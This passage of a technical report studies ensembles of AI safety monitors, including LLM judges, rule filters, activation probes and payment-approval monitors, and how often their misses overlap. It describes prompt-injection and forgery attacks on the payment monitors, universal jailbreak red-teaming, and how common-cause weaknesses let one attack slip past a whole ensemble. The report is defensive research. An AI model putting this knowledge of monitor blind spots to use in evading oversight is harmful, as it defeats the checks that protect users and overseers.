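A monitor's own miss rate was a poor guide to how many harmful actions it caught that the judges had missed. Extra rules for cloud services cut the filter's misses from 78 to 62, but every set of three judges had already caught the newly caught actions. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet for each set of judges it caught two or three actions that the set had missed.

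### Why Yang could not establish independence

The correlations between the filter and the judges were near zero, but there were too few joint misses to establish independence. Before collecting the final verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang decided to claim independence only if the 90% interval for a pair's odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. For three of the four pairs, the interval would have been too wide even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth pair, the rule filter and Sonnet, had enough data, but its interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35, extending below the 0.5 limit.

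All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.3. Yang had included pairs of judges as a check on this test, and discarded the test when one of those pairs, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, passed despite an odds ratio of 8.5. That pair couldn't have failed, because GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and Sonnet missed 17%, so their φ could not exceed 0.27.

The results also depend on the test set. The rule filter's 52.9% miss rate came from a set about cloud permissions, databases and software build systems, which its default rules don't cover. Even if the filter's misses were independent of a judge's, the filter would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed. With only 87 harmful actions, the set was too small to show whether the filter's misses overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' misses did with one another.

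Yang's project had supplied both the filter and all three collections, so a test on another team's data is useful. On 558 risky commands from that team, the rule filter missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Pairs that included the filter were no longer close to independent. On Yang's scale, they were a little under halfway from complete overlap to independence, which was still further than pairs of judges, at 11% to 19% of the way.

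Yang didn't hold false alarms constant when comparing misses. In the main test, Sonnet missed 95 harmful actions and raised false alarms on four of the 379 harmless ones. An earlier version of Sonnet missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. Some of the differences between judges may reflect how readily they flag actions. Even with the older Sonnet, though, misses overlapped much more between two judges than between a judge and the filter.

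Yang requested Opus 5 as a judge throughout, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, including most of the unfamiliar set. For 36 of those batches, the switch showed only in a log of which model handled each call. The filter's correlation with Opus was close to zero for both versions, so the switch doesn't explain the main result.

### How much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty

For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other monitors missed it. Yang estimated that differences in difficulty accounted for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses. The range is wide because the estimate again depends on the panel of monitors used to measure difficulty.

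| Monitors used to score difficulty | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule filter | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The rule filter's misses are only weakly related to which actions the judges find hard, so adding the filter made the difficulty score noisier and lowered the estimate. The unexplained part is therefore not evidence that the judges share a flaw.

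Yang also tested whether disguised commands caused the overlap. Harmful actions with encoded or indirect commands got past both judges in a pair less often than other harmful actions. Only 65 harmful actions had such commands, and no pair of judges jointly missed more than three of these actions, so the test could rule out only a strong effect.

### When a monitor asks for human review

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human instead of allowing or blocking them. The other judges each sent between 2 and 17, and the rule filter sent 3. The next table shows the five conclusions that depend on whether these actions count as caught or missed.

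| Result | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the filter and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions that GPT-5.5 caught after the other three judges missed them | 21 | 13 |
| Effective members in GPT-5.5's pairs with other judges | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

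Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are only changes in degree. Counting review as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better every time. It gave GPT-5.5 a miss rate of 1.4%, far lower than any other judge's. Otherwise the rate was 9.8%, barely lower than Opus's 10.9%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so we can't tell from the study which way of counting is closer to the truth.

A developer could instead send an action to a human whenever two monitors disagree, but this would miss every case in which both make the same mistake. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured how often two AI agents were both wrong when they assessed 82,332 network alerts. Each was wrong on about 19% of alerts. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.61. The agents agreed on 57% of the alerts that the system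 got wrong, so a reviewer who saw only disagreements would have missed those errors.

### Payment monitors that read different evidence

Yang's monitors all read the same proposed action, while the monitors in Zanolini's experiment also read evidence from different sources. A user asks an agent to pay a vendor, and the agent proposes an account and an amount, with a short justification. Three sources contain the correct details: the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record and the vendor's web portal.

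Zanolini ran four small open models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) on each of three sources, making twelve monitors. Each monitor read the proposed payment, the justification and one source, then approved or refused the payment. The attacks falsified details in a source, or put misleading text in a source or the justification.

A monitor can miss a fraud by approving it, or raise a false alarm by refusing a correct payment. An attacker might want either result, since blocking a company's payments also does damage. Most of the studies described so far measured false alarms on ordinary harmless inputs, whereas Zanolini's attacks were designed to cause them.

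### Lists of monitors that fail together

Zanolini recorded joint failures as lists of groups, a method from distributed computing, where engineers plan for several servers failing at once. Each group consisted of the monitors that gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments in a given attack. Zanolini kept separate lists for attempts to get frauds approved and attempts to block correct payments.

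The two lists determine whether any approval rule can withstand all the attacks. Let M be the full set of monitors, A any group on the wrong-approval list and R any group on the wrong-refusal list. A rule that never executes a fraud and never blocks a correct payment exists only if

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and R

A group from the first list and a group from the second must not together include every monitor. Suppose one such pair, A and R, did. If an attack makes every monitor in R refuse a correct payment, the only monitors left to approve it all belong to A. A different attack could make those same monitors approve a fraudulent payment while the rest refuse it. The verdicts would be identical, so any rule would get one of the two payments wrong.

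Zanolini gives an example with three monitors. One language model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a rule engine (a program that compares account numbers and amounts) reads the vendor record. If misleading text makes both models refuse a correct payment, only the rule engine approves it. If an attacker forges the vendor record, only the rule engine approves the fraudulent payment. The approvals are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish the correct payment from the fraudulent one. Replacing one model with a second rule engine solves this problem, because misleading text can then remove only one approval.

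If the condition holds, a simple rule works: execute the payment unless all the approving monitors belong to a single group on the wrong-approval list. Using this rule doesn't require knowing which monitors an attacker can persuade to refuse.

Zanolini's first experiment put groups of monitors from attempts to get fraud approved and attempts to get correct payments blocked into one list. Two of the groups together contained all twelve monitors, but both came from attempts to block correct payments, and neither could have approved a fraud. The combined list therefore made it seem that no rule could work. After seeing these results, Zanolini separated the two kinds of attempt, then fixed new predictions and tested them on new payments and attacks.

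### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals spread differently

In the second experiment, the wrong-approval list contained exactly three groups, each made up of the four monitors that shared a source. In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, all the monitors that wrongly approved the fraud read the same source.

The design explains part of this result, since an attack on the invoice can't reach a monitor that reads only the portal. But misleading text in the justification didn't make approvals spread across sources either, even though all twelve monitors read it. Zanolini optimised such text against individual monitors, and the best attempt got a monitor to approve only 8.3% of the frauds used for optimisation.

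The pattern was different for wrong refusals. The second list had five groups of eight to ten monitors, and each group included readers of all three sources. Most of these refusals came through the justification. When Zanolini hid it from the monitors, no attack led them to block more than 7% of correct payments for any model family.

Attacks often worked on models other than the ones they targeted. All 38 blocking attacks aimed at one or two model families made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma. Whether monitors belonged to the same family only weakly predicted whether they would refuse together, with a rank correlation of 0.17. How readily each model followed instructions in the text mattered more.

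### Counting sources instead of votes

Because the monitors that wrongly approved a payment all read the same source, Zanolini proposed executing a payment only if the monitors approving it read at least two sources between them. The next table compares this rule with several vote-counting rules on attacks that were not used to choose the rules' settings. The correct payments include some made under attack and some not.

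| Rule for executing a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote, the best vote count | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least five of twelve approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority | 0% | 57.1% |
| All twelve approve | 0% | 99.3% |

A forged source can lead four monitors to approve a payment, so a simple vote count has to require at least five approvals. That threshold rejects a correct payment when an attack on the justification leaves only two or three monitors approving it. The two-source rule can handle both attacks because it accepts two approvals from different sources and rejects four from the same source. The weighted vote does better than a simple count because it gives more weight to monitors that were accurate in training.

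The veto rule, which requires all twelve monitors to approve, stopped every fraud but was useless here because almost every attack caused at least one monitor to refuse.

The two-source rule blocked a smaller share of correct payments than the weighted vote, by 6.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 9.8). This met the standard Zanolini set in advance. When Zanolini tested the rules on attacks aimed at a model family left out of the training attacks, the advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points across four results, three of which fell below the 5-point margin Zanolini considered practically important.

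The rule also gives little protection against chance errors. If a forged source deceives the monitors that read it, one mistaken approval by a monitor on another source is enough for the fraudulent payment to go through. Requiring two approvals from outside any one source eliminated these cases but raised the share of correct payments blocked to 13.2%.

### A failed worst-case test

The two lists together covered all twelve monitors for one attack, which Zanolini had predicted would never happen. The attack made ten monitors refuse at least half of the correct payments. The other two, one Qwen and one Gemma, both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make them approve a fraud. No rule based on the twelve monitors' verdicts can therefore withstand both attacks.

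This made the worst-case result negative under the criteria set before the experiment. Across all the attacks together, the two-source rule is still better than counting votes, but it can't guarantee that every correct payment goes through.

Adding a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine that compared the payment with the vendor record, fixed the failure. Misleading text had no effect on the rule engine. Under the attack that had defeated the original twelve monitors, the rule engine and the two invoice readers still approved, so there were approvals from two sources. With the rule engine included, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count. Zanolini had also planned this comparison in advance.

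Zanolini's rule engine is useful because it checks whether two sets of figures match, whereas Yang's rule filter detects dangerous wording and fails when the wording is unfamiliar. The engine fails when someone has forged the record, and it works only when the record has fields to compare. If an attacker made every language model refuse, the engine would be the only approver left, and the two-source rule would block the payment.

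### Larger models

Zanolini repeated a sample of the first experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2, without fixing predictions in advance. Again, only monitors that read the attacked source gave wrong approvals.

Opus, Astra and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 cases. Each was wrong whenever its source contained forged details and right otherwise. When any two of these models read the same source, their misses therefore have a correlation of 1, even though different companies built them. A monitor that sees only a forged record cannot detect the fraud, so this correlation may not reflect a flaw that the models share.

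The models differed more in how often they wrongly refused. Misleading justifications made DeepSeek refuse 45% of correct payments, so it was about as easy to mislead as some of the small models. The justifications had no effect on Opus, Astra or Argon, though a misleading notice in a source made Argon refuse one payment. With Opus and Astra as the monitors, requiring two sources and taking a majority vote each stopped every fraud and blocked no correct payments. Counting sources is therefore better than counting votes only if an attacker can persuade some monitors to refuse.

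Attacks written for Opus changed none of 640 verdicts in one run. In a second run, one text made it refuse 11 of 40 correct payments, apparently because the text looked like a trace of tampering. A follow-up test confirmed this. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained such a trace, while the other three models refused none. The two runs cost only about $76, so they are weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

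### How many sources are really independent

Zanolini's experiment made its three sources independent, but in practice several sources may depend on the same upstream data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three rely on the same outdated data feed, that number is one.

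Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals can't raise the number, because the original three can still approve the action by themselves. He and Yu also prove that discovering another shared dependency can lower the number but not raise it. For example, two services that look like separate sources may both query the same database. He and Yu support these mathematical results with simulations, not with tests on real monitors.

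*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real facts have several independent sources. The study examined 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, and counted all lists issued by the same jurisdiction or body as one source. About three quarters of these people and organisations had only one source, and about 15% had three or more. These figures may overstate independence, because different issuers can copy from one another.

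They found a similar problem with 450 software packages, none of which had three independent sources confirming where the code came from. For 16% of the packages, three separate records seemed to confirm this, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, so an attacker who compromised one GitHub repository could forge both.

If an attacker can corrupt one of two sources, a monitor can detect that they disagree but can't determine which is right, so the safe choice is to refuse. With three sources, the two uncorrupted ones outvote the corrupted one. More generally, if an attacker can corrupt k of N independent sources, a vote is certain to recover the correct value only when N is greater than 2k.

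Pandey and colleagues tested this with payments based on five documents, one of which an attacker had altered. Four of the five models followed the attacker's text. When those four read all the documents together and nothing checked their answers, they made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. When the model read each document separately and a program compared the results, none of the 54 attacks on each model succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5%. The same model still read all five documents, so a flaw in how it reads could affect every source.

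## Building and testing an ensemble when misses are dependent

A developer who knows that classifiers' misses overlap still has to decide which classifiers to include in an ensemble, how to combine them and how much protection to claim. Each decision depends on false alarms as well as misses, because any ensemble can catch more harmful inputs by blocking more inputs overall.

### Veto, vote and combined score

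Besides the veto rule, there are two common ways to combine members' outputs. A majority vote blocks an input if most members flag it, and a combined score blocks it if the members' average score is high enough. The table shows what happens when members tend to err on the same inputs, compared with members that have the same error rates but err independently.

| Rule | Harm gets through if | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms |
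|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | every member misses it | more | fewer |
| Majority vote | most members miss it | more | more |
| Average score | the average is below the threshold | more | more |

The entries for the majority vote assume that each member is usually right. Dependence has an offsetting benefit only under the veto rule, because two members that block the same harmless input cause one false alarm instead of two.

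To compare the rules fairly, the developer has to keep the ensemble's total false-alarm rate the same for each rule. Suppose each member's scores are normally distributed on harmless inputs and on harmful ones, with the same spread but a higher average on harmful inputs. The averages are far enough apart that a member with a 1% false-alarm rate misses 1% of harmful inputs. The next table keeps the whole ensemble's false-alarm rate at 1%. In the last column, any two members' scores have a correlation of 0.5 on harmful inputs and 0.5 on harmless ones.

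| Ensemble | Misses, independent scores | Misses, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1% | 1% |
| Two members, veto | 0.036% | 0.29% |
| Three members, veto | 0.0018% | 0.16% |
| Three members, majority vote | 0.0003% | 0.085% |
| Three members, average score | less than 0.000001% | 0.037% |

If the correlated pair kept its original thresholds, it would miss 0.13% of harmful inputs but block almost 1.9% of harmless ones. To bring the pair's false-alarm rate back to 1%, the developer has to cut each member's rate to 0.53%, and each then misses 1.8% of harmful inputs instead of 1%. With a third member, each false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.36%, which raises each miss rate to 2.5%. The third member still helps, but much less than it would if the scores were independent.

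Adding a member can even increase the share of harmful inputs an ensemble misses. If two members missed exactly the same harmful inputs but raised independent false alarms, the pair would miss 1.9%, almost twice as much as one member alone. In Karne's tests of current guards, a pair held to 1% false alarms missed slightly more than its stronger member.

The overlap in false alarms matters much more for an average than for a veto. If the members' scores were correlated on harmful inputs but independent on harmless ones, three members under the veto rule would miss 0.17% of harmful inputs instead of 0.16%. The average would miss 0.0025% instead of 0.037%, because independent errors on harmless inputs cancel out and the developer can lower the threshold. A tester therefore also needs all the members' scores on the same harmless inputs.

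The ranking of the three rules in the table depends on the members being alike. If three specialists each caught every harmful input in a different third of the test set and nothing else, the veto rule would block every harmful input, while the majority vote would block none. Unlike a veto, an average also lets an attacker cancel out one member's high score by driving another's very low.

### The best combined score

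In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which rule misses least for a given false-alarm rate. For two members with scores s₁ and s₂, it flags an input when this ratio is above a threshold:

ratio = f_H(s₁, s₂) / f_B(s₁, s₂)

Here f_H is the joint density of the scores on harmful inputs, meaning how often each combination of scores occurs, and f_B is the joint density on benign inputs. Blocking a combination adds false alarms in proportion to f_B and catches harmful inputs in proportion to f_H. A developer with a fixed limit on false alarms should therefore block the combinations that catch the most harmful inputs per false alarm.

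By Sklar's theorem, each joint density is the product of the members' separate densities and a copula density c, which measures how much more often a pair of ranks occurs than it would under independence. The ratio becomes

ratio = [f_H(s₁) / f_B(s₁)] × [f_H(s₂) / f_B(s₂)] × [c_H / c_B]

Treating the scores as independent sets the last factor to 1. This factor does not cancel even if harmful and harmless inputs have the same copula, because the same score has a different rank in each group. A score that is average for a harmful input may be extreme for a harmless one.

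The effect of ignoring that factor depends on the members. For the identical members in the example, ignoring it does no harm, because an equal-weight average is the best score with or without the correlation. Now suppose that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, A misses 1% of harmful inputs and B misses 50%.

| Correlation between A's and B's scores | A alone | Combined as if independent | Best combination |
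|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 4.1% | 0.2% |

At a correlation of 0.5, B's score adds no useful information to A's, so the best combination ignores B. The independence formula gives B half of A's weight and nearly doubles the misses. At 0.8, the best combination subtracts half of B's score from A's. This could make sense if technical vocabulary raised both scores and B responded to little else, since subtracting B would remove the effect of vocabulary from A. But a negative weight is dangerous because an attacker could make a request look safer by adding text that raises only B's score.

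A developer can estimate the ratio by fitting a logistic regression to both members' scores on the same labelled inputs. The fit is least reliable where both scores are low, because few harmful inputs fall there.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler combination, a weighted average of the probe's and the guard model's scores before squashing them to between 0 and 1. Equal weights were nearly the best for that pair. They chose each pair's weight to minimise successful attacks on the same data they used to report the result, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are.

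### Choosing a member by what it adds

Accuracy is a poor guide to which classifier a developer should add to an ensemble. Suppose an ensemble misses 100 of 10,000 harmful inputs, and the developer can add either C or D. C misses 2% of all the harmful inputs, including 80 of those 100. D misses 30%, including 40 of the 100. Under the veto rule, adding C leaves 80 misses and adding D leaves 40, so D is the better addition even though it is much weaker on its own. Yang's rule filter was useful alongside language-model judges for the same reason.

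The comparison has to include false alarms. If D blocks more harmless inputs than C, the developer must make the other members block less to keep the total false-alarm rate the same, and their new misses may offset some of the 60 inputs that D rescued. The safest method is to add each candidate in turn, reset all the thresholds to give the same total false-alarm rate, and count the misses again. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing defences at several stages that weighs security against usefulness, memory and delay. In its tests, adding a filter for improbable text to a small guard model raised the security score from 54.0 to 69.6, but also increased the loss of usefulness from 0.8% to 9.1%.

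The developer should also use one set of inputs to choose members and another to measure the ensemble. Suppose 20 harmful inputs get past the current ensemble, and each of ten candidates would catch half of such inputs in the long run. The best of the ten will catch about 13 of the 20 by luck, but it will still catch only half of new inputs of this kind.

### Selection by mutual information

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that answer yes-or-no questions. It measures an ensemble by mutual information, which is how much the models' verdicts together reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. The method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most additional information about the answer.

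If the models' errors are independent, they prove, the best ensemble of a given size is simply the most accurate models. If the errors are dependent but equally likely whichever answer is correct, the information that model j adds to a chosen set S is

gain = I(Y; X_j) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)

where I is mutual information, Y the correct answer, X the verdicts and E the errors. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises a model for repeating verdicts the ensemble already has. The third rewards dependence between errors, which seems backwards but has the same explanation as the negative weight above: knowing how two models err together can help to correct them.

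Turkmen and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews. For the medical test they turned 4,183 multiple-choice questions into 8,366 statements, half of them true, and had 12 models judge each one. They used 80% of the statements to choose models and learn how to combine their verdicts, and used the rest to measure errors.

| Test | Ensemble size | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by mutual information |
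|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 5 models | 17.0% wrong | 16.3% wrong |
| General knowledge | 6 models | 14.9% wrong | 14.1% wrong |

The gains are small. In one of the medical runs, the best single model was wrong on 16.9% of statements, and choosing the five most accurate models barely improved on that. Four of those five were OpenAI models with strongly correlated errors. The mutual-information method kept the two strongest models and then added models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. A third method, which accounted for accuracy and repetition but omitted the term for dependent errors, added much weaker models to increase diversity and did worse on the medical questions.

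The best way to combine the models' verdicts is a yes-or-no version of the density ratio. It looks up how often each pattern of verdicts occurred with each correct answer, then picks the more probable answer. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns, and many were rare or absent in the data. The error rate on general knowledge was higher with all 13 models, at about 17.1%, than with six.

The researchers use a Gaussian copula to explain why adding models stops helping. If every model is wrong at rate ε and every pair of hidden scores has a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of models will together be wrong at a rate of

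Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

This floor is 0.05% when ε is 1% and ρ is 0.5. The copula, fitted to each pair of medical models, also reproduced how often larger numbers of models were wrong at once. The selection doesn't depend on the copula, because the information it uses was estimated from counts of actual verdicts.

That check is reassuring for models that are wrong on 17% to 34% of statements, but it is weak evidence about miss rates of 1% or below, where the choice of copula matters much more. In the earlier comparison at 1%, three members jointly missed about eight times as many inputs under the Clayton copula as under the Gaussian. Mutual information has a related limitation because it averages over all inputs. A group of attacks that gets past every member barely changes it if the group makes up 0.1% of the data. For a veto ensemble, counting the inputs that the other members miss is more direct.

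### Predicting when a guardrail is wrong

Another way to add information is to train a model on a guardrail's past mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate "correctness model" to predict, from an input and the guardrail's verdict on it, whether the verdict is right. The method is meant for services where privacy rules prevent people from reading users' messages, so the correctness model learns only from public, labelled data.

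The evaluation used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text, and each test used a dataset left out of training. The strongest method gave GPT-5.4 ten worked examples instead of training a new model. The table compares the best version of this method for each guardrail with the simplest alternative, assuming that every verdict is right.

| Guardrail | Verdicts that were right | Correctness model's accuracy | Share of wrong verdicts it identified |
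|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 62% |

Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 detecting harm better than these much smaller guardrails, rather than from information about their weaknesses. On a yes-or-no question, predicting that a verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict, so a correctness model is effectively a second safety classifier that receives the first one's answer as input. The gain was smaller for the two stronger guardrails, and two held-out datasets showed no improvement.

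Smaller, fine-tuned correctness models were more useful for ranking verdicts than for estimating how often the verdicts were right. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. But a service could accept the 24% to 36% of verdicts they ranked highest, depending on the guardrail, with no more than 10% of those wrong. It could send the rest to a stronger classifier.

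Faulkner and colleagues also found failures that several correctness models shared. A developer who pairs a guardrail with a correctness model has to count their joint misses, as with any other pair. These are the harmful inputs that the guardrail passes and the correctness model approves.

### What developers report about probes and guard models

Three leading developers have described systems that combine classifiers on a model's activations with language-model classifiers. Their main results are for whole systems and don't include the number of harmful inputs that both kinds of classifier missed.

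Anthropic gives the most detail, with Cunningham and colleagues reporting attack success rates for each classifier and each pair, along with the rank correlations described earlier. They matched every system to the same refusal rate on general conversations, but the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the small guard model did. Anthropic explains that the first stage of the cascade can tolerate more false alarms because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it.

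People hired to attack the production system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system without probes. This difference could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and we would see one or none about 12% of the time.

Google's cascade, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead uses the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and a prompted Gemini model for the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe and Gemini had different strengths, as their miss rates on four kinds of cyberattack prompt show.

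| Kind of prompt | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These differences make the pair promising, but they don't determine how many misses the two share. On known jailbreaks, the other classifier could miss anywhere from none to all of the 2.4% that the probe misses.

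OpenAI comes closest to reporting joint misses. For GPT-5.6, it gives the share of high-risk test conversations that its monitoring system caught from the prompt, from the model's reply, and overall. It doesn't define "overall", but if that means caught from either the prompt or the reply, the figures imply the following.

| Subject | Missed on the prompt | Missed on the reply | Missed on both | Expected if independent |
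|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

On this reading, joint misses in both subjects were about four times as common as they would be if misses were independent. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt caught only 0.8% of conversations that checking the reply did not. The two checks belong to the same monitoring system, so the figures don't describe the overlap between a probe and a guard model. The test set was also deliberately difficult. OpenAI later used the same safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the overlap may matter for those models too.

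### Allowing for a common cause

A developer who can't measure the overlap precisely can assume a cautious value for it. Reliability engineers do this with the beta-factor model described earlier, which Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for redundant safety equipment. If the common cause produces a fraction β of each member's misses, then for k members that each miss at rate p,

joint miss rate ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ᵏ

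In the table, each member misses 1% of harmful inputs. The last column gives the miss rate each of two members would need for a joint miss rate of 0.01%.

| β | Two members jointly miss | Three members jointly miss | Miss rate needed for a joint rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.62% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 40% | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.025% |

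Even with a β of 1%, adding a third member roughly halves the joint miss rate, whereas multiplying the members' miss rates would give a hundredfold reduction. Once the common cause accounts for most joint misses, the developer can reduce the joint rate only by improving the members or by finding one that the common cause doesn't affect.

To choose β for a pair, the developer can take the share of A's misses that B also misses and use the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose A's miss rate is 1% and B misses 5 of A's 50 misses. The estimate is 10%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 3% to 22%, so a cautious developer would use 22% and plan for a joint miss rate of about 0.22%. If B misses none of the 50, the 95% upper bound is still about 6%, so the developer can't justify assuming a joint miss rate below about 0.06%, however different the two designs are.

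This margin covers uncertainty about how much the classifiers' misses overlap on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who discovers the common cause of the misses and sends only inputs that exploit it, since all of those inputs get past the whole ensemble. The developer should therefore estimate β separately for each type of attack and plan for the highest estimate.

### A test procedure

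Taking the measurements in the following order catches the main errors before they affect the final estimate. The numbers in the example are invented.

1. **Run every member on the same inputs.** Collect harmful and harmless inputs, including several types of attack, and set the thresholds for the planned total false-alarm rate. Record each member's raw score as well as its verdict, and keep requests for human review as a separate category. Suppose the test has 10,000 harmful requests and two members.

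2. **Repeat the test with no safeguards.** The undefended model may refuse many of the requests anyway, and a classifier gains little by blocking those. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 6,000. Of these, A misses 90, B misses 120, and both miss 24. If the test involves a separate attack search for each member, run the search at least twice against the undefended model to find out how much agreement arises without any safeguard.

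3. **Repeat the runs.** Judges change their verdicts and attack searches depend on luck. Record how often each input gets through, because an attacker can try again. If a judge misses a request 10% of the time at random, 20 attempts will get it through with a probability of 88%.

4. **Check the label on every joint miss.** People who can't see the members' verdicts should read all 24 cases, mixed with some that the members caught. Suppose 9 turn out to be harmless. That leaves 15 joint misses among 5,991 harmful cases, with 81 misses for A and 111 for B.

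5. **Calculate exact intervals.** The joint miss rate is 0.25%, with a 95% interval of 0.14% to 0.41%. Independence predicts 1.5 joint misses, so the members clearly overlap. B misses 19% of the inputs that A misses, with an interval of about 11% to 29%, so a cautious β would be 29%. If many inputs come from the same template, resample whole templates instead. The number of inputs needed for a given precision follows from the earlier calculations for small counts.

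6. **Attack the assembled system.** Connect the members as they will run in production and aim a new search at all of them together. Measure false alarms again as well, since the seven-safeguard stack described earlier refused harmless prompts that no single-safeguard system had refused.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 illustrate the second and sixth steps. OpenAI used an automated search to find a universal jailbreak, then measured how many hacking tasks an attacker could complete with it. With blocking switched off, the attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, none. OpenAI's final result covers only that one attack. The UK AI Security Institute, which could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought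 and see the classifiers' verdicts during testing, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests, often within hours.
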